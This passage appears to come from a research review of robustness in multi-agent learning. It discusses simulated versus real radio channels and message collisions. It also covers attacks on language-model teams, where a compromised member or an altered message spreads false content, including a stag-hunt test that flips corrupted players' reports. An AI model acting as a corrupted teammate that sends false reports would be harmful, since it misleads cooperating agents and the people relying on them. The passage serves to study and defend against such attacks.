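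Early stopping raised measured robustness by 13.6% on average. Some of this gain could be real, since robustness kept changing after clean performance had levelled off. Retesting the chosen versions on new episodes and against newly trained attackers would show how much of the gain is real.

### Simulated channels and real radios

In most research, the environment and all the agents run on one machine. Wojtala and colleagues point out that real agents would have to compute on their own hardware and communicate by radio. They simulate radio faults as long gaps in which two agents can't exchange messages, and argue that with proper error detection, all channel faults have this effect. Their argument is reasonable for damaged packets, which a radio can detect and discard. It doesn't cover messages that arrive intact but late, or messages from a teammate that an attacker controls.

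Li and colleagues run their tests in simulators, though they describe the four environments as "real-world". The hand and drone simulators model real machines, and the other two use data from real traffic and power systems. Policies from the robot simulators may transfer to real robots, but that would not show how well they tolerate a real communication channel.

One partial solution is to measure a real channel and simulate it. Temporal Message Control does this with a model fitted to packet losses over Wi-Fi. The simulated loss rates and bursts are realistic, but they don't depend on what the team does. In a real network, the agents' own messages can interfere with each other.

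A simulator with a fixed loss rate can't show how the agents' own traffic affects message loss. Suppose each agent sends one message per step in a randomly chosen time slot out of 20, and messages sent in the same slot are all lost. A team of five then loses 19% of its messages on average, and a team of ten loses 37%. If agents learned to send less, fewer messages would collide, but repeating messages for safety could cause more collisions.

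Movement can also interrupt communication. A robot that drives behind a wall may lose contact just as it sees something its teammates can't. A trial with real robots would need to log every message sent and received, along with the robots' positions. Without those logs, an experimenter couldn't tell whether a failure came from the channel or from the policy.

### Language-model teams with altered messages

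Teams of language models face many of the same faults, but their messages are usually human-readable text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls these teams' robustness to attack underdeveloped and finds only a handful of dedicated benchmarks. It describes how an attacker can compromise a team member from the start or alter a message while the team is working, and how the false content can then spread through shared memory.

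The survey also describes MAGIC, a method that trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other by reinforcement learning. Researchers seem to have rarely trained a cooperative team of language models by reinforcement learning and then altered the messages between its members.

The test in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) appears to use prompted models rather than models trained together. They play a stag hunt, a game in which hunting a stag succeeds only if enough players join in, while hunting a hare is safe. The players report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. A report contains the player's choice, its confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason. The experiment flips the choices reported by corrupted players, and no player is told which players are corrupted or how many.

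This design records what each corrupted player originally chose, so the experimenters can tell a bad decision from a false report. How a report is altered could matter a great deal. If it is changed to "hare" but still gives a reason for hunting the stag, other players may notice the contradiction. Speaking order could also matter, since a false report from the first player reaches everyone else before they choose.

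Language models can also be wrong without any attack. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) studies models that answer a question together over a network, and distinguishes reliable, faulty and adversarial agents. A test has to measure how often honest agents mislead each other before it can measure how much damage an attacker adds.

The no-communication baseline also needs to be the full team without messages, rather than a single model. Suppose each of five models answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote without discussion is right 84% of the time. If the models discuss the question first and still score 84%, discussion has not improved their accuracy, even though the team does much better than a single model.
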